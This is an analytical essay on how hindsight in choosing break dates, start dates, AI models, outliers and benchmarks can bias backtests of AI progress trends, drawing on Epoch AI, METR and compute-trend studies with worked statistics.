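Epoch AI has a reason for the split besides its good fit. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers began to use much more reinforcement learning late in training and more computing power for each answer. Either change could plausibly have affected the rate of progress. A forecaster who knows that AI models are now made differently can justify treating the newer ones separately before the data clearly require it.

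AI development offers many candidate causes for a bend in a trend, and people tend to look for one after they have seen the bend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, first established that a line with a break fitted METR's data better than one without, and only then looked for an explanation. Training on human ratings of answers didn't fit, because OpenAI had used it by 2022. Step-by-step reasoning fitted better, although o1-preview came out many months after the estimated break. A reader then suggested separate lines for models with and without such reasoning. The author added them and took the result as good evidence that reasoning was the cause.

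This is legitimate, and the cause may well be right. But if the bend had come in 2022, training on human ratings would have been the natural place to split the data, and the reason for choosing it would have been just as respectable. Epoch AI warns that its two groups aren't perfectly distinct and that several related changes happened within the same few months.

Another defence is that the study is about whether progress has already sped up, so it should use all the evidence, including what came later. The held-out data then serve only to penalise curves that bend to follow noise. The case for a speed-up doesn't depend on the split either, since other accelerating curves also did well and a forecaster could have proposed a quadratic at any time.

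This defence holds for Epoch AI's main conclusion, but not for using the split's error as a guide to future errors. Epoch AI says that its expanding window "mirrors the forecasting use case". That is largely true for the quadratic, but no forecaster was ever in the situation that the split's early origins reproduce.

### Finding a break and dating it

A less committed way to allow for a change of pace is to estimate from the data whether the line bends and where. Epoch AI does this for its piecewise curve inside each training window. It fits a single line and a line with a break, then keeps the one with the lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a measure of misfit that adds a penalty of ln n for every parameter estimated from n observations. The search at each origin uses only the data up to then, so the date of the break contains no hindsight.

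Such a search could have helped in June 2024. The ECI values above are nearly flat for a year, and then the four AI models from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet lie almost exactly on a line that rises by 11.5 points a year. A forecaster who put a break at Claude 3 Opus and extended that line would have missed o1-mini and o1 by 5.7 points, compared with 10.5 for the unbroken line. But five AI models are very few for such a fit, and adding one earlier model can move the break.

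How quickly a search can detect a real change depends on the data. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Actual record-setting releases have been sparser and less regular than the simulated ones.

The backtest becomes unfair if the tester dates the break from the whole series and then uses that date at earlier origins. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis that came before its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted two straight segments that meet at a break to the scores of the 17 AI models that led the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024, where the slope nearly doubles. The analysis was retrospective, and Epoch AI didn't present it as a backtest. But a forecaster given that date at an origin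 in May 2024 would be using 19 months of later data.

There is also a question of whether the break is real, because a search over dates can find an apparent bend in a straight trend with noise. For a candidate date τ, let RSS₁(τ) be the sum of squared errors for the line with a break at τ, and RSS₀ the sum for the unbroken line. A standard measure of the improvement is the likelihood-ratio statistic:

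LR(τ) = n × ln(RSS₀ / RSS₁(τ))

If the analyst fixes τ in advance and there is no break, this statistic exceeds about 3.8 only 5% of the time. An analyst who searches for the break date reports the largest value over all the dates, which will often exceed 3.8 by luck. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains a more basic reason why the usual theory fails: the date of the break is a parameter that has no true value if the trend never changed.

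Andrews worked out how large the maximum gets by chance. Andrews (2003) later published more accurate thresholds in a correction to that paper. For a change in one parameter, they are:

| Dates searched | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 2.69 | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| Middle 70% of the series | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| Middle 80% | 7.58 | 9.11 | 12.59 |
| Middle 90% | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

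If the date were fixed in advance, a statistic of 9.11 would have a probability of only 0.25%. Searching the middle 80% of the series therefore creates about as many opportunities for a chance result as testing 20 independent dates.

Economists had already met this problem in American growth figures. Some had argued that the trend of postwar output contained a break, and that leaving it out inflated estimates of how long economic shocks last. Christiano (1992), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, objected that the usual p-values overstated the evidence for the break, because researchers had chosen its date after looking at the data. Once he allowed for this, the evidence didn't justify giving up the unbroken trend.

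Epoch AI searched the middle 80% of its dates, so the 5% threshold for its break is 9.11. It doesn't report LR, but its scores on the Akaike information criterion (AIC) imply a value. These are 48.8 for the single line and 43.6 for the broken one. AIC adds 2 for each parameter, and subtracting these penalties of 4 and 8 leaves 44.8 and 35.6, a difference of 9.2. Epoch AI's BIC scores give 9.1, which differs only because of rounding. The break is therefore almost exactly on the threshold, with a p-value of about 5%. Treating 8 April 2024 as a date fixed in advance would give a p-value of 0.2%.

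Neither AIC nor BIC corrects for the search over break dates, because both treat the date as one ordinary parameter. The broken line therefore has the better AIC whenever LR exceeds 4, and the better BIC whenever LR exceeds 5.7. On a long series with no break, the maximum LR across candidate dates would exceed either threshold more than 10% of the time. Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random resamples of its 17 points, and the broken line had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%. This is good evidence that the bend doesn't depend on one or two AI models, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate, because the resamples come from data that already contain the bend.

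Even the 5% is approximate, because Andrews's thresholds are for long series. Two other versions of the test use the same thresholds and differ only in whether they divide the improvement in fit by the errors of the broken or the unbroken line. They would nearly agree with LR on a long series, but on these 17 points they come to about 12 and 7 respectively. The first is clearly significant, while the second doesn't reach the 10% level.

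O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the thresholds also work badly when the explanatory variable is highly persistent or when some observations are much noisier than others. Calendar time is as persistent as a variable can be, and the oldest ECI scores are by far the least certain. But Epoch AI's segments have to meet, so neighbouring dates give more similar fits, which should lower the true threshold. One could get a better answer by simulating many 17-point series from a straight trend with realistic noise, running the same search on each, and counting how often LR reaches 9.2. O'Reilly and Whelan's own remedy, a form of bootstrap, is similar.

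All these tests compare the bend with a single straight line. Epoch AI notes that it didn't compare the bend with smooth exponential growth, which would also look like a bend when fitted with two straight segments. The April 2026 study partly filled this gap.

The date of the speed-up is much less certain than an exact day like 8 April implies. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which ends before the first reasoning models came out. This seems to count against the view that they caused the speed-up, but the shape of the curve may explain it. The curve's two segments have to meet, so it can't jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden rise in level, the steeper segment has to start before their release to reach them. The split can fit a sudden rise directly because its segments don't have to meet.

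An apparent error in the data may also have moved the break earlier. The data behind the April 2024 date list Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points, with a release date in May 2024. Epoch AI's September 2026 follow-up lists two versions, one from May 2024 at 127.2 points and one from September 2024 at 132.7. The older table seems to have paired roughly the later version's score with the earlier version's date, which placed a record-setting model several points too high just after the supposed break.

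The date of the break in METR's series is no firmer. According to Epoch AI, the series sped up by 40% in October 2024, while the LessWrong post put the break in February or March 2024. When the post's author repeatedly removed a random fifth of the data and searched again, 90% of the estimated dates fell between the start of 2023 and about May 2024, months before Epoch AI's date. If a backtest treats either date as known, its early forecasts will depend on which analysis the tester read.

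### Curves that agree about the past

Several curve shapes can fit the same points about equally well, and the tester then has to choose between them on other grounds. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of the TH1.1 results, shows how wide the choice is. The reanalysis estimates task difficulty, the AI models' ability and the path of that ability over time together, rather than in two separate fits as METR does. It also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

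The author tried four paths: a straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic, a power law, and a saturating curve that levels off. To compare them, the author used a score that leaves out one observation at a time and asks how probable each path made it, given all the others. The four scores differed by about 6 points at most, which the author treats as equally good. Their forecasts differ a great deal. These are the average dates at which the 50% time horizon reaches two lengths, with 95% intervals:

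| Path | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months for one-month tasks and 31 months for 125-year tasks. The saturating curve almost never reaches either length. The author warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

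The data do rule out some possibilities. The power-law path could have shown slower-than-exponential growth, but the estimates did not support that. The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the estimated date hardly moved from the prior assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that results go back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When the author refitted the four paths to all the data, their scores differed by only about 3 points. But the older AI models introduced a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly. The author thought a line with a break near o1 would look better on METR's original charts, but didn't fit one because the computation is slow.

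A leave-one-out score doesn't test forecasting, because the curve is still fitted to AI models released after the one left out. A backtest is, in principle, better at telling the curves apart. But their forecasts differ little over the next six months and diverge by years only towards the end of the decade, so a six-month backtest gives little help with a forecast for 2028. A backtest is also open to hindsight, because someone who has seen the next few AI models can choose the curve that happens to suit them, and that curve fits the earlier data no worse than its rivals do.

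## What happens when the start date, the AI models or the outliers are chosen with hindsight?

A tester who has settled on a straight line still has to decide which observations to fit it to. The start date alone can change the forecast a great deal. In its January 2026 table, METR fitted the trend in time horizons from three different years, and the last two columns here follow from its doubling times:

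| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches 167 hours in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

A person works about 167 hours in a month. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, so reaching 167 hours takes a 31-fold increase, or 4.97 doublings. Multiplying 4.97 by each doubling time and adding the result to November 2025 gives the dates. The earliest and latest are almost 18 months apart.

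METR's uncertainty range is too narrow to cover the differences between start dates. For the 2023 start, its interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which puts the 167-hour horizon between May 2027 and February 2028. The dates from the other two starts both fall outside that range. METR calculates the interval by resampling tasks and runs, so the interval doesn't reflect the choice of start date. METR gives no interval for the 2024 start.

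The start dates of fits are also easy to mix up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, estimates recent growth at about 10 times a year by averaging a four-month doubling time, which it attributes to AI models from 2024 and 2025, and a three-month doubling time, which it attributes to models from 2025 alone. In METR's table, these rates belong to fits that start in 2023 and 2024, so the post seems to have dated each one a year too late.

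### Why a test that begins in 2024 favours the fastest line

Suppose a tester in 2026 compares the three rates on AI models released since 2024. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes on the TH1.1 tasks. Extrapolating from there at the three rates gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 36, 97 or 400 minutes. The fastest rate comes by far the closest to METR's value of 320 minutes. That result was almost certain, because METR estimated the fastest rate from AI models released during those same months.

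A proper backtest avoids this leak by refitting the line at each forecast origin. But starting in 2024 also removes the origins at which a fit to only a short, recent period would have failed. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November version. A forecaster who used only that year's data would have estimated a doubling time of 16 years. A test that begins in 2024 leaves out this forecast, which makes relying on recent data look safer than it was.

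The late start was a risky choice even in 2025. At o3's release in April, a trend line through GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 has a doubling time of 76 days and puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about 830 minutes, 2.6 times METR's value. Adding the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 raises the doubling time to 144 days and lowers the forecast to 200 minutes, too low by a factor of 1.6. These figures are only a rough guide because METR's own fits include more AI models, but they suggest that the start date that best describes 2024 and 2025 in hindsight wasn't the best one to forecast from at the time.

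A late start date can be legitimate, for example if someone proposed it before the held-out data existed. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report in March 2025 suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, although it had only six data points. A forecaster could therefore have used the 2024 start without hindsight for AI models released after that report.

There can also be a reason to choose a start date that is unrelated to the trend. METR hasn't rerun any AI model from before 2023 on the TH1.1 tasks, and its fit from 2019 uses the older TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A tester who wants every horizon to come from the same tasks therefore has to start in 2023. There is no similar reason in METR's data to start in 2024.

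A tester can set the start date by a rule, such as "use the last 24 months", and apply it at every forecast origin, or report the results for several start dates. Epoch AI did the latter in a study of what drives the growth of training compute (the amount of computation used to train an AI model). It tried start years from 2017 to 2019 and got very similar results, which is more reassuring than an argument for any one year.

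### The date that separates fitting from scoring

The tester also chooses the first forecast origin, the date when fitting stops and scoring begins. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) analyses the effect of trying many such dates and reporting the most favourable one.

They compare a simple regression with a larger one that contains it plus one or more extra predictors. A straight line and a quadratic are related in this way, since a quadratic is a straight line with one more term. The test adds up how much smaller the larger regression's squared errors are on the held-out data, and divides the sum by the variance of the errors. If a single extra predictor is worthless, then on a long series the statistic behaves like

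√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ

where ρ is the share of the data before the split, and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Since ρ is less than one, ln ρ is negative. It is the average price of estimating a useless parameter, and it is higher when the tester has less data to estimate it from. For any split fixed in advance, the formula gives the correct 5% threshold.

Trying every split between 10% and 90% of the series raises a test's false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to 15% with one worthless predictor and nearly 22% with five. To keep the rate at 5% with one predictor, the tester would have to count a result as significant only if the smallest p-value from the search was below 1.3%.

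Late splits are the riskiest. Searching only between 80% and 90% of the series is enough to push the false-positive rate above 10%, probably because short scoring periods overlap less. Moving the split from 10% to 20% removes one ninth of the held-out data, while moving it from 80% to 90% removes half, so trying several late splits gives the tester more nearly independent chances of a lucky result. Late splits are also worse at detecting a predictor that really helps.

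Hansen and Timmermann tested whether the gap in interest rates between riskier and safer corporate bonds helps to forecast monthly American stock returns, using data from 1926 to 2010. It appears to help if scoring starts between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but the evidence disappears if scoring starts earlier or later. The smallest p-value is 3.4%, but it rises above 10% after correction for the search over start dates. The dividend yield, another common predictor, passes even the corrected test.

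These thresholds are for long series, so they don't apply exactly to a dozen AI models, but the advice to split early still makes sense. Epoch AI's backtest of eight curves starts scoring as soon as it has four or five observations, which leaves little room to choose a convenient date and keeps the scoring period as long as possible.

### Which AI models go into the fit

A forecaster can tell on the day an AI model is released whether it is state of the art, and later releases don't change the answer. The forecaster could have applied the state-of-the-art rule at any forecast origin, if someone had tested the AI model by then.

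A list of important AI models can introduce hindsight, because importance often becomes clear only later. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. A system could qualify by having more than 1,000 citations, by its historical importance, by a major advance on earlier results or by its use in a notable setting. Citations take years to build up, so nobody could have applied the first criterion when the systems came out. For the same reason, Sevilla and colleagues chose the systems from 2020 onwards by judgement. This selection is reasonable for a history, but a forecaster who used the list in a backtest with an origin in 2015 would know which systems of the time people would still remember in 2022.

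AI models can also drop out of a backtest because they are no longer available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 AI models for TH1.1. It left some out because they had been far behind the leaders at release and were unlikely to affect the trend, which a forecaster could have known at the time. It left out others because they were no longer available to the public or needed too much work to run in the new set-up. A forecaster in 2023 could have used those models, so a backtest on the 14 uses different data from what was available then.

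In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about their selection rule. To project AI capabilities to 2030, they took METR's 80% time horizons and fitted a line to only the 10 AI models, out of 32, with "gpt" in their names. The rule includes gpt-oss-120b, an AI model whose weights anyone can download, but excludes OpenAI's own o3 and every Claude model. The resulting doubling time is about 7 months, and the line reaches roughly 5,000 times GPT-4's level by 2030.

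O'Neill and colleagues fit a trend to all the available data and project it forward. They don't hide any later observations or claim a forecasting record, so there is no backtest for hindsight to contaminate. The selection also made little difference, as the same fit to all 32 AI models gives 6.8 months. In a backtest, though, applying the selection rule would require some foresight. When GPT-2 came out in February 2019, a forecaster could not have known that OpenAI would still be using the GPT name for some of the leading AI models six years later.

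Another filter in the same paper could bias a backtest more. O'Neill and colleagues fitted exponential curves to 298 data series on AI and kept the 158 that met several conditions, including that the series was growing and that the curve explained at least half of the variation. They then picked 12 of these to show. Anyone who backtested exponential growth on the 12 would be using series that had already passed a test for exponential growth, and that test included the held-out years.

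Forecasters need to check case by case how much the choice of AI models changes a trend. In its study of training compute, Epoch AI tried counting the 5, 10 and 15 leading AI models at any time, and the slope didn't change significantly.

### How one Go program bent the compute trend

A single unusual AI model can change a trend, as estimates of growth in training compute show. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than a tenfold increase each year.

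The main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from an image classifier of 2012 to a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017, with 300,000 times as much compute. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the trend rests on 15 systems. OpenAI selected results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and had published enough detail for an estimate. It listed some influential work with small training runs separately. This included the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which used only 0.089 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, kept up for a day.)

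OpenAI's worked examples provide enough data for a small version of the fit. It uses the examples that were larger than every earlier one, with sizes estimated from processor time. AlphaGo Zero's figure is calculated from the 300,000-fold increase.

- AlexNet, September 2012: 0.0058 petaflop/s-days
- *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, November 2013: 0.0062
- VGG, September 2014: 0.12
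- Deep Speech 2, December 2015: 0.25
- Google's translation system, September 2016: 79
- AlphaGo Zero, October 2017: about 1,700

The next system to test the lines on is GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from May 2020. According to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite, it used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, or about 2,600 petaflop/s-days.

| Runs in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for GPT-3 | Too high by a factor of |
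|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3.2 months | 355,000 | 136 |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.8 months | 30,000 | 12 |

Dropping AlphaGo Zero, one of the six runs, cuts the forecast's error from a factor of 136 to a factor of 12. A tester who already knows GPT-3's compute therefore has a strong incentive to call AlphaGo Zero an outlier.

The reason that one point matters so much is visible in the formula for the slope of a least-squares line:

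b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄) yᵢ / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the date of run i, x̄ is the average date and yᵢ is the logarithm of the compute. Each run affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the average date. AlphaGo Zero is 30 months from the average and Deep Speech 2 is 8 months, so an error in AlphaGo Zero's compute estimate changes the slope almost four times as much as the same error in Deep Speech 2's. OpenAI aimed to get its estimates right only to within a factor of two or three.

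Without AlphaGo Zero, the end point is Google's translation system, whose value is even less certain. OpenAI multiplied its estimate by about 32 to allow for the extra data used to train the production version. Without that adjustment, and with the other runs unchanged, the doubling time for the first five runs would be 5.4 months instead of 3.8.

Including AlphaGo Zero makes growth look faster before October 2017 and slower afterwards. Compute rose only 1.5-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, a doubling time of more than four years, and Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled. Without AlphaGo Zero, the previous record in this small set is the translation system's, and the doubling time from that system to GPT-3 is about 9 months.

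### Separating the outliers after the fact

Sevilla and colleagues divide the history of AI compute into eras and the recent systems into two groups. Compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. From late 2015, they place the largest systems, beginning with AlphaGo, on a separate trend line that starts 10 to 100 times higher and doubles about every 10 months. They think Amodei and Hernandez got a faster rate because they fitted the two groups together.

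Sevilla and colleagues classified the systems using a Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations the logarithm of a system's compute is from the average for systems published around the same time. They counted a system from 2016 or later as large-scale if its score was at least 0.76, and dropped any system with a score below −2 as unusually small. They explain that they first picked the outliers by eye and then set the thresholds to match.

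A forecaster also could not have applied the rule at the time, because the average includes systems published up to about two years after the one being classified. A forecaster in 2017 would have had to wait until 2019 to classify AlphaGo Zero.

The results of splitting the systems into two groups hardly depend on the exact threshold. Lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 raises the number of large-scale systems from 20 to 32, but their doubling time changes only from 10.3 months to 11.6. Starting the modern era in 2010 or 2012 also gives almost the same slope. But all of these checks assume that there are two separate groups, and Sevilla and colleagues say that they aren't confident of that. They prefer this assumption partly because it predicts developments after 2017 better than a single trend does. That was a good reason to believe it in 2022, but the same years can't then serve as held-out data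 for testing it.

When Sevilla and colleagues look only at record-setting systems, the result depends on whether they include AlphaGo Zero and its sister program, AlphaGo Master. Compute doubles about once a year after 2015 if both are included, but grows at roughly its earlier pace if they are left out. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to record-setting systems because outliers dominate the results. The same caution applies to time horizons, where people usually fit trends only to AI models that were state of the art at release.

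Epoch AI left out both Go programs when it returned to the question in 2024, because they "single-handedly warp the trend". With them included, the best-fitting curve slows around 2018 and then grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, compared with Epoch AI's main estimate of 4 to 5. Epoch AI also considered the programs untypical of machine learning, because they played games and used most of their training compute to simulate games for data.

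Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year, doubling every 5.2 months. Another Epoch AI page dates this trend from 2020 and gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. A series limited to language models since 2020 excludes a Go program from 2017. That definition is sensible today, but a backtest of the series would rely on knowledge that forecasters lacked in 2018, when OpenAI's chart mixed vision, speech, translation and games because nobody knew which would lead.

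One of Epoch AI's tables lists AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 230 times less than OpenAI's chart implies. If that figure is right, AlphaGo Zero did not set a compute record. The table may contain an error, but the discrepancy is still a reason to check an outlier's measurement before arguing about whether to exclude it.

### What an outlier rule fixed in advance looks like

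A usable rule has to give an answer at each forecast origin from the data available then. For example:

1. For each AI model released so far, fit the line to all the others and calculate what it predicts for that one, with a standard error.
2. Leave the AI model out of the fit if it misses the prediction by more than three standard errors.
3. Repeat the check at the next origin, so that an AI model can return if later releases support it.
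4. Never drop an AI model from the held-out data.

Removing outliers with hindsight matters most, because removing a held-out AI model also removes the forecast's error on that model. If a future AI model is as surprising as AlphaGo Zero, the forecast will miss it, so the backtest should count such misses.

On the six compute runs, this rule would have kept AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero used 16 times as much compute as the line through the first five runs predicts, but those runs are so scattered that one standard error is a factor of about 17. The forecast for GPT-3 would then have been off by a factor of 136, which is the error that a backtest of this line without hindsight would report.

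A forecaster could instead have excluded a whole category, such as game-playing programs, as long as they wrote down the exclusion before the results came in. The wording of the exclusion matters. In 2017, "programs that play games" and "systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning" would both have excluded the same Go program. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning to train their leading language models, so the second wording might eventually exclude the systems the forecast is about.

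If nobody set a rule in advance, the tester can still report the error with and without the doubtful AI model, as Epoch AI did with its growth rates. Readers can then see how much the error depends on including that model.

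## What happens when the benchmarks and tasks are chosen with hindsight?

Even a line fitted to every leading AI model since 2019 depends on the tasks those models had to do. METR's original suite has three parts. SWAA consists of 66 single steps in software work that take a person a few seconds. HCAST has 97 tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks of eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues report these success rates:

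| AI model | Released | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 40% | 0% (assumed) | 0% (assumed) |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | April 2025 | not listed | 65% | 40% |

A tester who wanted a single benchmark for a backtest of 2023 to 2025 would choose HCAST. By then every leading AI model scored close to 100% on SWAA, and until April 2025 none that METR lists scored above 11% on RE-Bench. But leaving out RE-Bench also leaves out its sudden rise to 40%, which a trend fitted to the earlier scores would have missed. (METR counts a RE-Bench run as a success only if it matches the average person's result, so gradual progress below that level doesn't show.)

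### Why long-lived benchmarks look smooth

We can use the formula behind the ECI to roughly estimate how long a benchmark stays useful. The expected score rises from 10% to 90% as capability increases by 2 ln 9 / α, or about 4.4/α points, where α is the benchmark's slope. If the best AI models gain 15 points a year, that rise takes 3.7 years on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08 and 1.4 years on one with a slope of 0.21.

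Suppose two benchmarks measure the same progress in capability. On the first, scores rise gradually over several years. On the second, they stay near zero, shoot up and then level off, so a backtest that covers many years probably won't include that benchmark. If a tester then reports that benchmark scores follow predictable curves, that is partly because the backtest left out the unpredictable ones.

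If AI models improve at a skill twice as fast, a benchmark for that skill lasts half as long. Long-lived benchmarks therefore tend to cover skills in which progress was slow.

Few old benchmarks are still informative. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues that found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be. Combining benchmarks, as Epoch AI does for the ECI, reduces the problem.

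### Benchmarks that start near zero, and one that was abandoned

Developers often build a new benchmark from problems that current AI models can't solve. Kwa and colleagues give two examples: HellaSwag, a 2019 test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 set of expert questions. In both cases the developers filtered the problems against the best AI models of the time.

Filtering lowers the first score by more than the AI models' ability justifies. Suppose an AI model's chance of solving a candidate question, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so that it solves half of them on average. The developer runs it once and keeps only the questions it fails. Its score on those is zero by construction, but its average chance of solving them on a second attempt is

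∫ p(1 − p) dp / ∫ (1 − p) dp = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

The score therefore rises from 0% to 33% without any progress. If the developer keeps only the questions that the AI model fails five times in a row, the score still rises to 14%.

A backtest brings in hindsight if it also runs older AI models on a benchmark made up of questions that the best AI models of, say, 2024 could not answer. The older models will mostly fail these questions too, so the chart shows a flat line up to the benchmark's launch and a rise afterwards, which can look like a sudden acceleration.

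HCAST is less exposed to this because METR didn't try to make its tasks as hard as possible for AI. But METR also labelled its longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible, which it says it chose partly because current AI models struggled with them. Each additional kind of messiness lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. Progress was about as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, though. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

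People can also drop a benchmark from a backtest after finding faults in it. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues described SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, as an industry standard. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI had audited 138 problems that AI models often failed and found that the automatic tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. The training data of leading AI models had also included some of the benchmark's problems.

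SWE-bench Verified has faulty tests, which hold scores down, and leaked problems, which push them up, so dropping it from a new forecast makes sense. But dropping it from a backtest with an origin in 2025 uses the results of a later audit. A forecaster at the time would probably have relied on the benchmark.

### Writing tasks for AI models of the past

METR began its time-horizon work with only HCAST and RE-Bench, which it ran on nine AI models from 2023 and 2024, and the resulting trend was too uncertain to be useful. A METR researcher, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, described an early chart based on AI models released within six months of one another. When METR extended the chart's trend line by a year, the 95% interval for the time horizon ran from 30 minutes to 2 years.

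To get a longer series, METR needed results for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both fail every longer task, which leaves their time horizons undefined, so METR wrote SWAA to measure them roughly five years after they came out. Because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available by then, METR used the closest substitutes OpenAI offered and kept the original models' release dates.

These few old AI models have a large effect on the trend because, like AlphaGo Zero in the compute data, they are far from the average date. In a set of 12 leading AI models from GPT-2 to o3, GPT-2 and GPT-3 account for two thirds of the total squared distance from that date. If other short tasks had given both of them horizons twice as long, METR's doubling time would have been about 230 days instead of 207, and if the horizons had been half as long, it would have been about 188. Horizons ten times as long would have given about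 310 days, and horizons a tenth as long about 155, but one of the paper's authors thinks a difference that large is unlikely.

Task writers who knew how GPT-2 performed on each question could have put it almost anywhere on the chart by choosing which questions to include. METR guarded against this by writing a preliminary set of 71 tasks without running any AI model on them. It then cut the set to 66, without using any AI results, by removing the tasks that more than one of its human testers failed. It also developed the prompt for the AI models on a separate set of tasks.

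This is a good safeguard against picking individual tasks to fit the trend, but the authors still knew that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were weak, and they aimed for tasks of 2 to 15 seconds to measure those two models. They had also already seen a trend in newer models. According to one author, Claude wrote many of the SWAA tasks, so a much later model helped decide which tasks GPT-2 was tested on.

Scoring can also introduce error, because some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice questions with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and METR's curve doesn't account for guessing. This affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3, and METR says it doesn't change the results meaningfully.

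A difference in how people were timed could matter more. The clock for SWAA starts after people have read the general instructions, but on METR's tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes the longer tasks look longer relative to SWAA's short ones, which probably makes growth since GPT-2 look somewhat faster.

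Critics have also asked whether SWAA makes the link between task length and difficulty look stronger than it is. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the link is clear only among the shortest tasks. A commenter refitted the line without SWAA and found almost the same slope, with average success falling by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length instead of 7.2. But R², the share of the variation the line explains, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. One of METR's authors replied that METR built SWAA to widen the range of task lengths, and that any real relationship will have a lower R² over a narrower range. The similar slopes support that explanation.

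Forecasts are more sensitive to SWAA than this slope is. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* repeated METR's analysis using only the HCAST tasks that had never been public, to exclude any that AI models might have seen in training. The forecast date for month-long tasks moved to mid-2039. METR researchers pointed out that this filter had removed all the SWAA tasks, and with them the AI models from before 2023. Restoring both returned the date to mid-2030.

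There are also few tasks at the upper end. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the best AI models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range with just 14 METR tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all of the roughly six tasks of two to four hours. Most tasks in the one-to-four-hour range involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning, areas where AI developers have worked hard to improve their models. Progress may be slower where they haven't, which is one of Epoch AI's explanations for the steadier trend on WeirdML V2.

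### Does the recent trend predict the old one?

Kwa and colleagues used a retrodiction, a backtest run backwards, to check whether the long-run trend depends on SWAA. They fitted a line to the AI models from 2023 to 2025 using only HCAST and RE-Bench, extended it back to 2019, and compared it with the line through all the AI models and tasks.

| Version of the paper | 2023–2025, without SWAA | 2019–2025, all tasks |
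|---|---|---|
| First, March 2025 | 191 days | 212 days |
| Later, with o3 added | 172 days | 207 days |

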